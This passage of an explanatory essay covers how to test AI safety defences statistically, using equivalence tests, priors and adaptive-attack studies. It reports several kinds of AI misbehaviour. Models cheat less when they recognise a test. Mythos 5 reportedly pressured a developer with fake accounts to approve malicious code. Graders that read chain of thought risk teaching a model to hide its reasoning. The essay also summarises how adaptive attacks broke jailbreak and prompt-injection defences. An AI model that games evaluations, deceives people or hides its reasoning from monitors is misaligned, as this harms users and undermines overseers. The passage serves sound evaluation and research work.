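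Nearly all of these bring the two arms closer together, and a larger sample doesn't correct any of them.

A test has a floor effect when the harm rate is already so low that a defence has little room to reduce it. Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5 operating a computer probably had one, because every successful attack came from a single scenario and the probes had nothing to prevent in the other 13. The probes' benefit was clear in the coding tests, where attacks succeeded in many more scenarios.

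Old attack prompts are likely to cause floor effects, because developers may already have trained their models to refuse them. The team could fix this by choosing prompts that sometimes defeat the unfiltered system. The test would then measure the filter's effect on hard cases, so the team would need to know how common those cases are in real use to calculate a monthly benefit.

### Models that recognise a test

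A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can also produce a floor effect. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on its pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). An earlier AISI study of sabotage by AI models found that every model tested could reliably distinguish the study's scenarios from real use when asked to.

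These results show that models can recognise tests, and that one of them often considers the possibility unprompted, but they don't show how much its behaviour changes as a result. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes the same complaint about Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic had examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits, and a judge model found that awareness of being tested had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

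One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, and sometimes added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Adding the line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

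A drop that large would make a defence much harder to evaluate. Suppose a monitor halves the rate of cheating. If the rate without the monitor is 34%, detecting the effect with 80% power takes about 100 runs per arm. If that rate is only 7% because the model has recognised that it is being tested, it takes about 630. A team that planned for the higher rate could easily get a null result from a monitor that works well in use.

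A warning in a model's instructions might also appear to work only because it makes a test more obvious, so that the model behaves better during the test but not afterwards. Training can raise the same doubt. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an AISI evaluation in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models recognised that they were being evaluated.

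A team can partly check for this by running its test with and without a line like peralice's. If the line changes the results a lot, the team should be wary of applying the test's conclusions to real use, because they depend on what the model has been told. If the line changes nothing, the check is inconclusive, because the model may have recognised the test without it.

### Defences that failed against stronger attacks

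Most published tests of AI defences use a fixed list of attacks. The designers of a defence may have seen those attacks, or similar ones, while building it. A low attack success rate then shows that the defence handles familiar attacks. Many defences that did well against fixed lists have failed against adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or adjusts for the particular defence.

Researchers first documented this pattern in image recognition, where an attacker changes an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Standard attacks use gradients, which measure how each small change to the image affects the classifier's answer. Seven of the defences made these gradients useless or misleading without making the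 classifier much harder to fool. Attacks designed to work around this problem defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

Many researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks of their own, but this was often not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 more published defences, although the designers had generally tried adaptive attacks themselves. People may not be very good at breaking a defence they have just built, or may not try hard enough.

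Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise for language models. They tested 12 defences against jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful answers from a model, and against prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The automated attacks started with a set of candidate prompts, scored how well each did against the defence, and used the scores to write better candidates. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to succeed, and they assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power.

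| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that marks untrusted text or repeats the user's task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% for both |
| An automatically optimized safety prompt | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% for each |
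| A separate model that detects attacks | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel | succeeded in every case |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

Some defences had looked much stronger against fixed attacks. Only 2% of attacks in a standard set of prompt injections reportedly succeeded against MetaSecAlign. In Nasr and colleagues' own tests, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the humans collectively succeeded on every one, while the automated search succeeded on 69%.

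Prompt Sandwiching is essentially the defence that cut one agent's attack success rate by 4.8 points in Bounite and Iklassov's repeated runs. The two findings are compatible because repeating the user's task helps against attacks written without the defence in mind but does little against a determined attacker who can keep trying.

### A defence that held

Deep and colleagues tested nine configurations, including the undefended system and two combinations of defences. Their attacker sent ten prompts per round and built on whatever had worked best so far. After 25 rounds, the five defences that relied on a model to recognise attacks or follow security rules had each leaked something, but none had leaked all three secrets. When the researchers continued, all five did, the weakest after 39 rounds and the strongest after 277. A team that stopped after 25 rounds would have greatly overestimated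 the stronger defences.

The exception was an output filter, ordinary software that blocks any answer containing text from the hidden instructions. The filter alone and a combination that included it were each tested in three runs of 500 rounds, and neither leaked anything. Deep and colleagues give the total as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000. When they removed the filter from the combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted minor fragments of the instructions.

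It makes sense that an attacker can't get a text-matching program to break its rule by persuasion. But the scoring shared a weakness with the filter. It counted a leak only if it found matching text in the answer, so an answer that revealed a secret in altered form could have passed the filter and gone uncounted. The test may therefore have missed the leaks that this filter is most likely to miss. Scoring some answers known to contain altered secrets would have been a useful positive control. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and their paper recommends the company's product.

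### How much harder adaptive tests are

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks against seven defences and an undefended model. For each defence, they recorded the success rate of the most effective attack of each kind. On one small open model, the average of these rates rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another, it rose by 11.5 points. The average increase over the two models was 15.8 points.

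These figures probably exaggerate the difference. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save computing time, ran the adaptive ones on 40 cases from a "vulnerable subset", so some of the increase could come from the choice of cases. With only 40 cases, a success rate of about 40% also has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points. Picking the most effective of six attacks tends to favour results that noise has pushed upwards.

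Even so, the adaptive attacks in this study succeeded much less often than those of Nasr and colleagues. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign let through at most 50% of them, compared with 71% to 96% in the earlier study. The two studies used different models, cases and attack budgets, so surviving an "adaptive" test can mean very different things. He and colleagues also propose their own defence, RETA, which kept the success rate of every adaptive attack below 10%. The history of such results is a good reason not to rely on this one until someone else has tried to break RETA.

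They do check whether the agent still completes the user's task, which avoids another source of false benefits. An agent that gives up whenever it reads an outside document will resist prompt injection well, but it will be useless for tasks that require reading one.

### What the failures imply for null results

Most of the defences that later failed had at first shown a benefit, often a large one. Their failure is direct evidence that tests with fixed attacks can greatly overstate a defence's benefit, but much less direct evidence about defences that showed no clear benefit to begin with. A company that chose defences by whether they showed a benefit against a fixed list of attacks would have adopted most of the 12 that Nasr and colleagues broke.

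The failures do give reason to expect less from any new defence of a similar type, including one whose test was inconclusive. They also suggest that a precise null result against familiar attacks is a bad sign, because such attacks usually make a defence look better than it is. If 3,800 ordinary prompts per arm revealed no benefit, the company would have little reason to expect the filter to do better against people trying to get around it, unless the filter was meant for attacks that the list left out.

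How far these failures apply to other defences depends on how researchers chose which ones to attack. Nasr and colleagues chose their 12 to cover a range of techniques, and Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate particular lessons, so neither set was a random sample. If the 12 had been chosen at random, the failure of all of them would imply with 95% confidence that at least 78% of similar defences would fail. Researchers may also be less inclined to publish an attack that didn't work. The nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined are better evidence, because they were nearly all the defences of their kind at one conference, and the claims made for two of them survived.

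The choice also leaves out some types of defence. All 12 depend on a model's ability to recognise an attack or stick to its task. None is a simple rule applied to the output, like the filter that withstood Deep and colleagues' tests. He and colleagues left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted material, because they thought a fair comparison would need different tasks. If the company's filter is a classifier that looks for suspicious requests, it resembles the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues defeated, and the company should expect skilled attackers to get past it.

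### Experts and casual attackers

A defence that experts can defeat may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues say that detectors can be useful because they block some unsophisticated attacks. But the researchers wanted to know only whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, so they did not design their tests to measure this benefit.

An adaptive test can even hide such a benefit. Suppose each attempt on the company's system succeeds 3% of the time without the filter and 2% with it, independently of earlier attempts. An attacker who makes 200 attempts will succeed at least once 99.8% of the time without the filter and 98.2% of the time with it. By this measure the filter looks almost worthless, although it prevents a third of harmful answers and raises the average number of attempts needed from 33 to 50. This is a ceiling effect, the reverse of a floor effect, because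 the attacker makes so many attempts that almost any defence would seem to fail.

Measuring how much work an attack takes avoids this problem. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, reports that AISI's experts found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. Counting the systems they defeated would therefore have shown no progress. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, which gets around a model's safety rules in general, rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours.

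Whether this extra work matters depends on who is attacking. Suppose 1% of the company's million risky requests a month come from experts who always get around the filter, and the filter cuts the success rate of the other requests by 1 percentage point. The filter would still prevent 9,900 harmful answers a month, almost five times the 2,000 it needs to pay for itself. That break-even figure assumes every harmful answer costs 500 dollars. If the experts want something far more dangerous than everyone else does, most of the harm could come from the 1% of requests that the filter doesn't affect.

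Casual attackers can also copy experts, because anyone who finds a published way around the filter can use it without any skill. If nobody had a way around it, the filter would prevent 10,000 harmful answers a month. It would still be worth keeping if up to 80% of risky requests used the published method. The company's test of 400 prompts per arm can't show what that share will be, because it depends on what attackers do after the filter is in place.

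## Testing that an effect is too small to matter

A team that wants to drop a defence needs evidence that the defence does little. A null result from a small test provides hardly any, since noisy data can hide a large effect, but an equivalence test can provide it. This test starts from the assumption that the effect is large enough to matter, and the team needs data precise enough to reject that assumption. Noisy data therefore make it harder for the team to support its claim.

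Drug researchers developed the method to show that a new, cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The usual version, two one-sided tests, dates from a 1987 paper by Schuirmann. Lakens explained it to psychologists in *Equivalence Tests* (2017) and supplied a spreadsheet and software for the calculations. Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* credits the underlying idea to Hodges and Lehmann, who pointed out in 1954 that researchers can't show that two averages are exactly equal, but can test whether they differ by less than the smallest difference of practical interest.

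### Two one-sided tests

Before testing, the team chooses a margin, which should be the smallest effect worth having. Suppose the company decides that a change of less than 2 percentage points in either direction wouldn't matter. That margin is very wide, since 2 points amounts to 20,000 harmful answers a month.

The company then runs two tests on its 800 results. One checks whether the data rule out a filter that increases harm by 2 points or more, and the other whether they rule out a filter that reduces harm by 2 points or more. Each divides the distance between the measured difference and the margin by the standard error:

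increase of 2 points: (1.0 + 2.0) ÷ 1.10 ≈ 2.7

reduction of 2 points: (2.0 − 1.0) ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.9

A one-sided test at the 5% level needs a value above 1.645. The company can therefore rule out that the filter adds 2 points of harm, but not that it removes 2 points. The company hasn't shown equivalence, because that requires both tests to succeed.

The 90% confidence interval gives the same answer more quickly. It extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the measured difference, so it is 1.0 ± 1.8 points, or about −0.8 to +2.8. The company can claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin, and the upper end is outside it. The interval also includes zero, so the company can conclude neither that the filter has an effect nor that its effect is negligible, even with a margin of 2 points.

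The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% at one end. The risk of wrongly claiming equivalence is still at most 5%, because a true effect outside the margin must be either above or below it, not both.

### How many prompts equivalence takes

Lakens gives a formula for the sample size, which assumes that the true difference is zero. For two success rates that both equal p, and a margin m, 80% power requires

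n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

prompts per arm. The 1.28 replaces the 0.84 in the formula for detecting a difference, because noise can push the result past either end of the margin and the team has to guard against both. The table uses a harm rate of 2.5% in both arms, halfway between the two rates in the example.

| Margin (points) | Harm per month at the margin | Prompts per arm |
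|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | $10 million | 1,040 |
| 1.0 | $5 million | 4,200 |
| 0.5 | $2.5 million | 16,700 |
| 0.2 (break-even) | $1 million | 104,000 |

With 400 prompts per arm, the interval extends about 1.8 points on either side of the result. With a margin smaller than that, the company could not have shown equivalence even if it had measured no difference between the arms, unless the harm rates had turned out much lower. With a margin of 2 points, it had about a 13% chance of showing equivalence if the filter had no effect.

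The test needs even more prompts when the effect is small but real. If the filter reduces harm by 0.3 points and the margin is 0.5, the test has to distinguish 0.3 from 0.5, which takes about 75,000 prompts per arm.

Sending the same prompts to both versions also helps here, because the required number then depends on how often the two versions give different results on the same prompt. If they disagreed on 1.5% of prompts, the company would need about 5,100 prompts, each sent to both versions, to show equivalence within 0.5 points. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) measured such disagreements in 1,707 comparisons between AI models and their compressed versions, which are cheaper to run. Accounting for the pairing typically cut the required sample to about a quarter of its size. But Singh's sample sizes are too small for the stated 80% power. Singh calculates them using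 0.84 where Lakens uses 1.28, which gives a power of about 60% when the true difference is zero. For one widely used set of exam questions, Singh gives a sample size of 2,164, but it should be about 3,000.

In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. Similarly, a system without a filter could give as many harmful answers as one with it, but to different and more dangerous requests. If some harms are much worse than others, the company should weight them by severity or test the worst ones separately.

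### Four possible results

A team can test the same data for a difference from zero and for equivalence, which gives four possible combinations of results. The table shows what each would mean for the filter with a margin of 0.5 points. All the intervals except the company's own are invented.

| | Equivalent | Not equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| **Not significantly different from zero** | 90% interval of −0.2 to +0.4. Any benefit is too small to matter, so the company can drop the filter. | 90% interval of −0.8 to +2.8, the company's result. The test supports neither keeping the filter nor dropping it. |
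| **Significantly different from zero** | 90% interval of +0.1 to +0.4. The filter works, but not well enough to matter. The company can drop it. | 90% interval of +0.3 to +1.7. The filter works and may be worth having. The company can keep it, but hasn't shown that the benefit exceeds the margin. |

An example in Lakens's textbook shows that the same measured difference can lead to different conclusions at different sample sizes. Researchers want to show that carrying heavy boxes tires people without changing their mood, and they treat anything under half a point on the mood scale as negligible. A difference of 0.32 points is inconclusive with 15 people per group. With 200 per group, it is significantly different from zero and also narrowly passes the test for equivalence.

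The results in the left cells justify dropping the filter only if the test had assay sensitivity, because a test that is poor at detecting the filter's benefit makes equivalence easier to show.

A low harm rate causes a similar problem. In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5 operating a computer, a margin of half a percentage point would be useless, because even probes that stopped every attack would have cut the attack success rate by only 0.39 points.

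The company still has to choose after an inconclusive result, and it may have good reasons to keep or drop the filter that don't depend on either test.

### Showing that removal does little harm

In a non-inferiority test, a company that wants to remove a filter only has to show that the system without it isn't worse by more than the margin. Researchers use this test when a new treatment is allowed to be very slightly worse than the existing one but not noticeably worse, often because the new one is cheaper or easier.

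The company uses only one of the two one-sided tests, so it looks only at the upper end of the 90% interval, which is 2.8 points in the example. Without the filter, the system could plausibly give 28,000 more harmful answers a month, costing $14 million. The company therefore can't call removing the filter safe with a margin of 0.5 points, or even 2.

The test now needs fewer prompts because only noise in one direction can make it fail. With a margin of 0.5 points and a true difference of zero, 80% power requires about 12,100 prompts per arm instead of 16,700. With the break-even margin of 0.2 points, it requires about 75,000 per arm.

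A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the filter, whereas an ordinary significance test puts it on whoever wants to add one. With 400 prompts per arm, neither side is likely to have enough evidence. A company that required proof before any change would therefore keep the filter if it already had one and leave it out if it didn't, on the same evidence.

### Three-sided testing

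In the grid of four results, one that is significantly different from zero and not equivalent does not necessarily show a worthwhile benefit. If the company had counted 12 harmful answers without the filter and 4 with it, the 95% interval for the reduction would have been about 0.1 to 3.9 points. That would show that the filter helps, but possibly by only a tenth of a point.

Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, recommend a procedure that closes this gap, which medical statisticians published in 2010. It checks whether the effect lies below the margin's lower end, inside the margin or above its upper end. For the filter, with a margin of 0.5 points:

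- If the whole 95% interval is below −0.5, the filter does meaningful harm and should go.
- If the whole 90% interval is between −0.5 and +0.5, the effect is negligible.
- If the whole 95% interval is above +0.5, the filter has a meaningful benefit and should stay.
- Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

The claims of harm and benefit need the wider interval because, when a filter's effect is negligible, the team has two chances to make a false claim, one of harm and one of benefit. The equivalence test stays the same, so a team that already planned to run one loses no power by adding the other two checks.

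The company's 95% interval of −1.2 to +3.2 overlaps all three regions, so its result is inconclusive. With 12 harmful answers in the unfiltered arm, the company could have shown a meaningful benefit only if the filtered arm had 2 or fewer.

Isager and Fitzgerald illustrate the procedure with a company that is unsure about a sales tactic and regards any change under $10,000 a month per branch as negligible. It will ban the tactic if sales fall by more than that, require it if they rise by more, and let branches choose if the effect is negligible. If the result is inconclusive, it will keep collecting data. Like the company, a safety team could link each result to an action before the experiment starts. It would also have to decide whether to keep the filter on while testing continues, because either choice could have serious drawbacks.

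### Where the margin comes from

All of these tests depend on the margin, and Isager and Fitzgerald call choosing it the hardest part. For the filter, the obvious margin is the break-even effect of 0.2 points, because below that the filter costs more than it saves. A margin of 0.5 points would be too wide, because an effect of 0.4 points would count as negligible even though the filter would save a million dollars a month more than it cost.

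Testing against the right margin takes more than 100,000 prompts per arm, or 75,000 for a non-inferiority test. Automated testing might make that affordable, but finding so many varied and realistic attacks would be difficult. Many teams also can't put a price on the harm, so they have no break-even effect to use.

Some researchers base the margin on previously measured effects. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to compare eight models with similar scores, because the gap between them and another group of models was 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7. This is sensible for deciding whether models belong in the same group. For safety measures, past effects show what is typical, but a measure with a smaller effect can still be worth keeping. If most filters prevent 5 points of harm, the benefit of a new one that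 prevents only 1 point may still far outweigh its drawbacks.

Lakens describes a version of this approach for repeats of earlier experiments, in which the margin is the effect that the original study had 33% power to detect. In one original study, people who had seen organic food judged others more harshly. A larger repeat with 184 people found a difference of 0.03 points on a 7-point scale. The rule gave a margin of 0.38 points, and both one-sided tests succeeded, so the repeat ruled out an effect that the original study would have had a reasonable chance of finding.

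Other researchers rely on convention. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because this was about 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists traditionally call a small effect. It also noted that human raters typically disagree by more than 3 points. Isager and Fitzgerald advise against such general benchmarks, and this one would be too large for the filter. When 3% of answers are harmful, the standard deviation of a single result is about 17 points, so 0.2 standard deviations is 3.4 points. Even a filter that prevented every harmful answer would count as having a negligible effect, because it would lower the rate by only 3 points.

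If theory and costs provide no margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the team has the resources to test for. With 400 prompts per arm, that is about 3.2 points, which is again more than the whole harm rate. This margin reflects what the sample size can show, but an effect smaller than the margin could still matter.

### Margins chosen to suit

A fair criticism is that a team can pick whatever margin gives the answer it wants. The company's 90% interval ends at 2.8 points, so with a margin of 3 points, the filter would count as equivalent to no filter on the basis of 800 prompts. A manager who wanted to save a million dollars a month could choose that margin and present the result as rigorous.

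Published work shows milder versions of the problem. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of where extended reasoning by AI models fails, claims equivalence within 5 points. But the researchers also used 5 points as the threshold for the effect they wanted to rule out, and they acknowledge that their result is compatible with an effect of that size. More often, papers state no margin at all. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh says readers therefore have no stated standard to check the claims against, but doesn't say the claims are false.

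The best protection is to write down the margin and the reason for it before testing. The people who would bear the harm should have some say in the margin, because a wide one saves the company money. A team that has already seen its data can still report which effect sizes the data rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of AI models that grade other models' work, calculates the smallest margin that each null result would have passed. It calls these margins exclusion bounds and says they are not claims of equivalence. In one comparison, the measured effect was 0.08 standard deviations but the bound was 0.43, so the study advises treating the result as inconclusive. The company could similarly report, accurately, that its data rule out reductions of more than 2.8 points, which clearly would not justify dropping the filter.

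I don't think arbitrariness is a good reason to avoid equivalence tests altogether.

A team that sets no margin still decides how large an effect it is willing to lose, but does so without disclosing the decision. Publishing the interval for the effect also lets readers apply their own margin.

### Small losses that add up

Even an honestly chosen margin can mislead a company that removes many defences one at a time, because losses that each fall within the margin can add up to one that matters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* states that its bounds apply to a single comparison and don't limit small effects that build up over repeated generations of a system.

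Suppose the company has ten filters, and each costs a million dollars a month and lowers the harm rate by 0.3 percentage points. With a margin of 0.5 points and enough prompts, each removal would probably pass the test. If the effects add up, removing all ten would raise the harm rate from 2% to 5%. The company would save 10 million dollars a month and cause 15 million dollars of harm.

A margin equal to the break-even effect prevents this financial loss, because a removal that adds less than 0.2 points of harm saves more than it costs. But ten such removals could still raise the harm rate from 2% to nearly 4%, and the people harmed wouldn't receive the savings.

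The company can limit the drift by comparing each new version with the original system instead of the previous one, and by capping the total increase. Testing the filters together can also take far fewer prompts. Five filters with a break-even effect of 0.2 points each have a combined break-even effect of 1 point, and an equivalence test with that margin takes about 4,200 prompts per arm instead of 104,000. If the combined test fails, though, the company won't know which of the five filters mattered.

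### A trial with 153 novices

A randomized trial of AI and laboratory work shows how easily a null result can be mistaken for evidence of a negligible effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with the skills needed to make a virus. If AI gives beginners no practical help, safeguards against biological misuse have much less to prevent.

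The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests. Participants worked alone over eight weeks on tasks that included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The main outcome was whether they completed all three.

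Four of the 77 participants with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of −9.9 to +6.9. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI more than doubling a beginner's chance of success, or with AI cutting it by three quarters.

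The same method gives a 90% interval of about −8.3 to +5.4 points. The interval extends past a 5-point margin at both ends, so the trial does not show equivalence. It also does not show that AI raises success by less than 5 points, the one-sided test that matters most for safety. An increase of 5 points would take the success rate from 6.6% to nearly 12%. To show equivalence within 5 points with 80% power, the trial would have needed about 390 people per group, five times as many as it had.

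They had planned for a much larger effect, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, so that about 75 people per group would be enough. The tasks were far harder than expected, and Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Active Site, which ran the trial, acknowledges in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

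Other results from the trial suggest some benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and participants with AI got further on 21 of 22 monitored steps. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

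The trial does rule out the effect that many people expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 biologists, biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters before the results came out. Their median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it, and that gain of 15 points is far outside the interval. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion. The trial supports that conclusion if a substantial increase means 15 points, but not if it means 5.

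The survey also offers a rough way to choose a margin. The median forecaster put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, where "major" meant at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. The median rose to 0.7% when forecasters assumed that a future trial would find success rates of 5% without AI and 25% with it. If the risk rises linearly with the gain in success rate, a gain of 5 percentage points would add 0.1 percentage points to the risk. For an outbreak that costs a trillion dollars, the added expected loss is a billion dollars, which is hard to call negligible. The estimate is crude because it rests on opinions, and forecasters may have taken a high success rate as a sign that AI had become more dangerous in other ways too.

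Lowering a risk estimate after this trial is still reasonable. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. In a February 2026 post published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's researchers agrees that lowering the estimate is reasonable, but also urges companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them.

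Even a precise result would have applied only to those tasks and models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on computer-based biology tasks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's transcripts and notebooks to find out what went wrong in the AI group. Of the 60 participants who requested materials for the DNA task, 27 used the wrong fragments in their last attempt and four more used the wrong assembly method. Of the 29 who got both right, 12 succeeded. The mid-2025 models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes.

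## Keeping a defence on prior belief

A team with an inconclusive test can keep its defence because of what it believed beforehand. For the company's filter, the argument has three steps:

1. Before the test, the team had good reason to expect the filter to prevent more than 2,000 harmful answers a month.
2. The test was too weak to overturn that expectation.
3. The team should therefore still expect the filter to pay for itself, and should keep it.

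Step 2 is easy to defend here because the test had only 15% power against a 1-point reduction, so its result shouldn't change anyone's opinion of the filter much. But an engineer who expected the filter to do nothing also has little reason to change their mind, and could use the same weak test to argue for dropping it. The case for keeping the filter therefore depends almost entirely on how good the reasons in step 1 are.

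A weak test still provides some evidence, so step 3 also needs care. A team that runs ten tests of this size and dismisses each as too small is making a mistake, because the ten tests pooled together would have about 80% power to detect a 1-point reduction.

### Where a prior comes from

Statisticians call the earlier belief a prior. It is a probability distribution over the filter's effect, so it describes both the effect the team expects and how sure the team is.

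Prior belief in a defence can come from knowing how it works. If a program deletes every answer that contains a certain password, the password won't leak in plain text, and this is clear without running thousands of test prompts. Most defences depend on more steps. A written warning helps only if the model connects it with the current request, gives it more weight than the attacker's text and then acts on it. If each step has an independent 70% chance of working, all three will work only about a third of the time.

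A team can also argue from larger or more extreme experiments, in which the effect is easier to see, but it must then assume how the effect shrinks as exposure falls. A tenth of the exposure does a tenth of the harm if harm is proportional to exposure, but may do none if harm begins only above a threshold.

The record of similar measures is often the best check on the other two, because it includes defences whose designers also had a convincing mechanism. Suppose the company had run large tests on ten earlier filters and found an average reduction of 0.4 points. An engineer who expects 1.5 points from the eleventh should be able to explain what makes it different. The public record is discouraging, since adaptive attacks have defeated most of the defences that researchers chose to retest.

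A prior is easier to trust if the team writes it down before the test, along with its sources and the results that would change the decision. Forecasters wrote down their predictions for the laboratory trial with 153 novices before seeing the result. If they had waited, they could have persuaded themselves that they had never expected AI to help much.

### Two people and one test

Suppose two engineers at the company write down their priors. The sceptic thinks most filters do very little, and gives the reduction a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The optimist has seen similar filters work and gives it a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. If the priors and the sampling noise both follow a bell curve, which is a reasonable approximation here, each engineer's new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and the measured difference:

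new estimate = (1 − w) × prior mean + w × measured difference

w = prior standard deviation² ÷ (prior standard deviation² + standard error²)

The weight w is larger when the test is precise or the prior is vague. With a measured difference of 1.0 points and a standard error of 1.10, the results are

sceptic: 0.829 × 0 + 0.171 × 1.0 ≈ 0.17

optimist: 0.548 × 1.5 + 0.452 × 1.0 ≈ 1.27

| | Sceptic | Optimist |
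|---|---|---|
| Estimated reduction before the test (points) | 0 | 1.5 |
| Weight given to the test | 17% | 45% |
| Estimated reduction after the test (points) | 0.17 | 1.27 |
| Standard deviation after the test (points) | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Chance that the reduction exceeds 0.2 points | 47% | 93% |
| Expected gain from keeping the filter, per month | −$150,000 | $5.4 million |

The sceptic's estimate is just below the break-even effect of 0.2 points and the optimist's is well above it. The sceptic would drop the filter and the optimist would keep it, although they saw the same data and used the same formula.

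The test made both more confident that the filter is worth keeping. The sceptic's probability rose from 34% to 47%. The optimist's rose from 90% to 93%, even though the optimist now expects a smaller reduction, because the test also made it less likely that the filter is very bad.

A small change in the prior would reverse the sceptic's decision. With a prior mean of 0.05 points instead of 0, the new estimate would be 0.21 and the sceptic would keep the filter. Nobody can justify a prior mean to within 0.05 points, so the sceptic should treat the choice as too close to call. The optimist's conclusion would hold under a much larger change in the prior, but it is only as sound as the reasons for expecting 1.5 points.

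### OpenAI's accidental test

OpenAI had to make a similar judgement in May 2026 about one of its training rules. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and a second model can monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that a monitor that could read the chain of thought was much better at catching cheating on coding tasks than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

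The rule is meant to keep that reasoning informative. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a grader, often another model, rewards it for doing well. If the grader penalizes suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave such reasoning out and misbehave anyway, so OpenAI avoids these penalties.

The experimental evidence for this fear is mixed. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* reports that training against problematic reasoning can teach a model to hide it, but that earlier studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning in general makes reasoning harder to monitor.

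OpenAI then built a system to detect breaches of the rule, ran it on past training runs and found that some graders had been reading the chain of thought. In the training of the model GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories, or complete attempts at a task. OpenAI had in effect tested what happens when the rule lapses. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's analysis. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes three kinds of evidence that the lapse did little damage.

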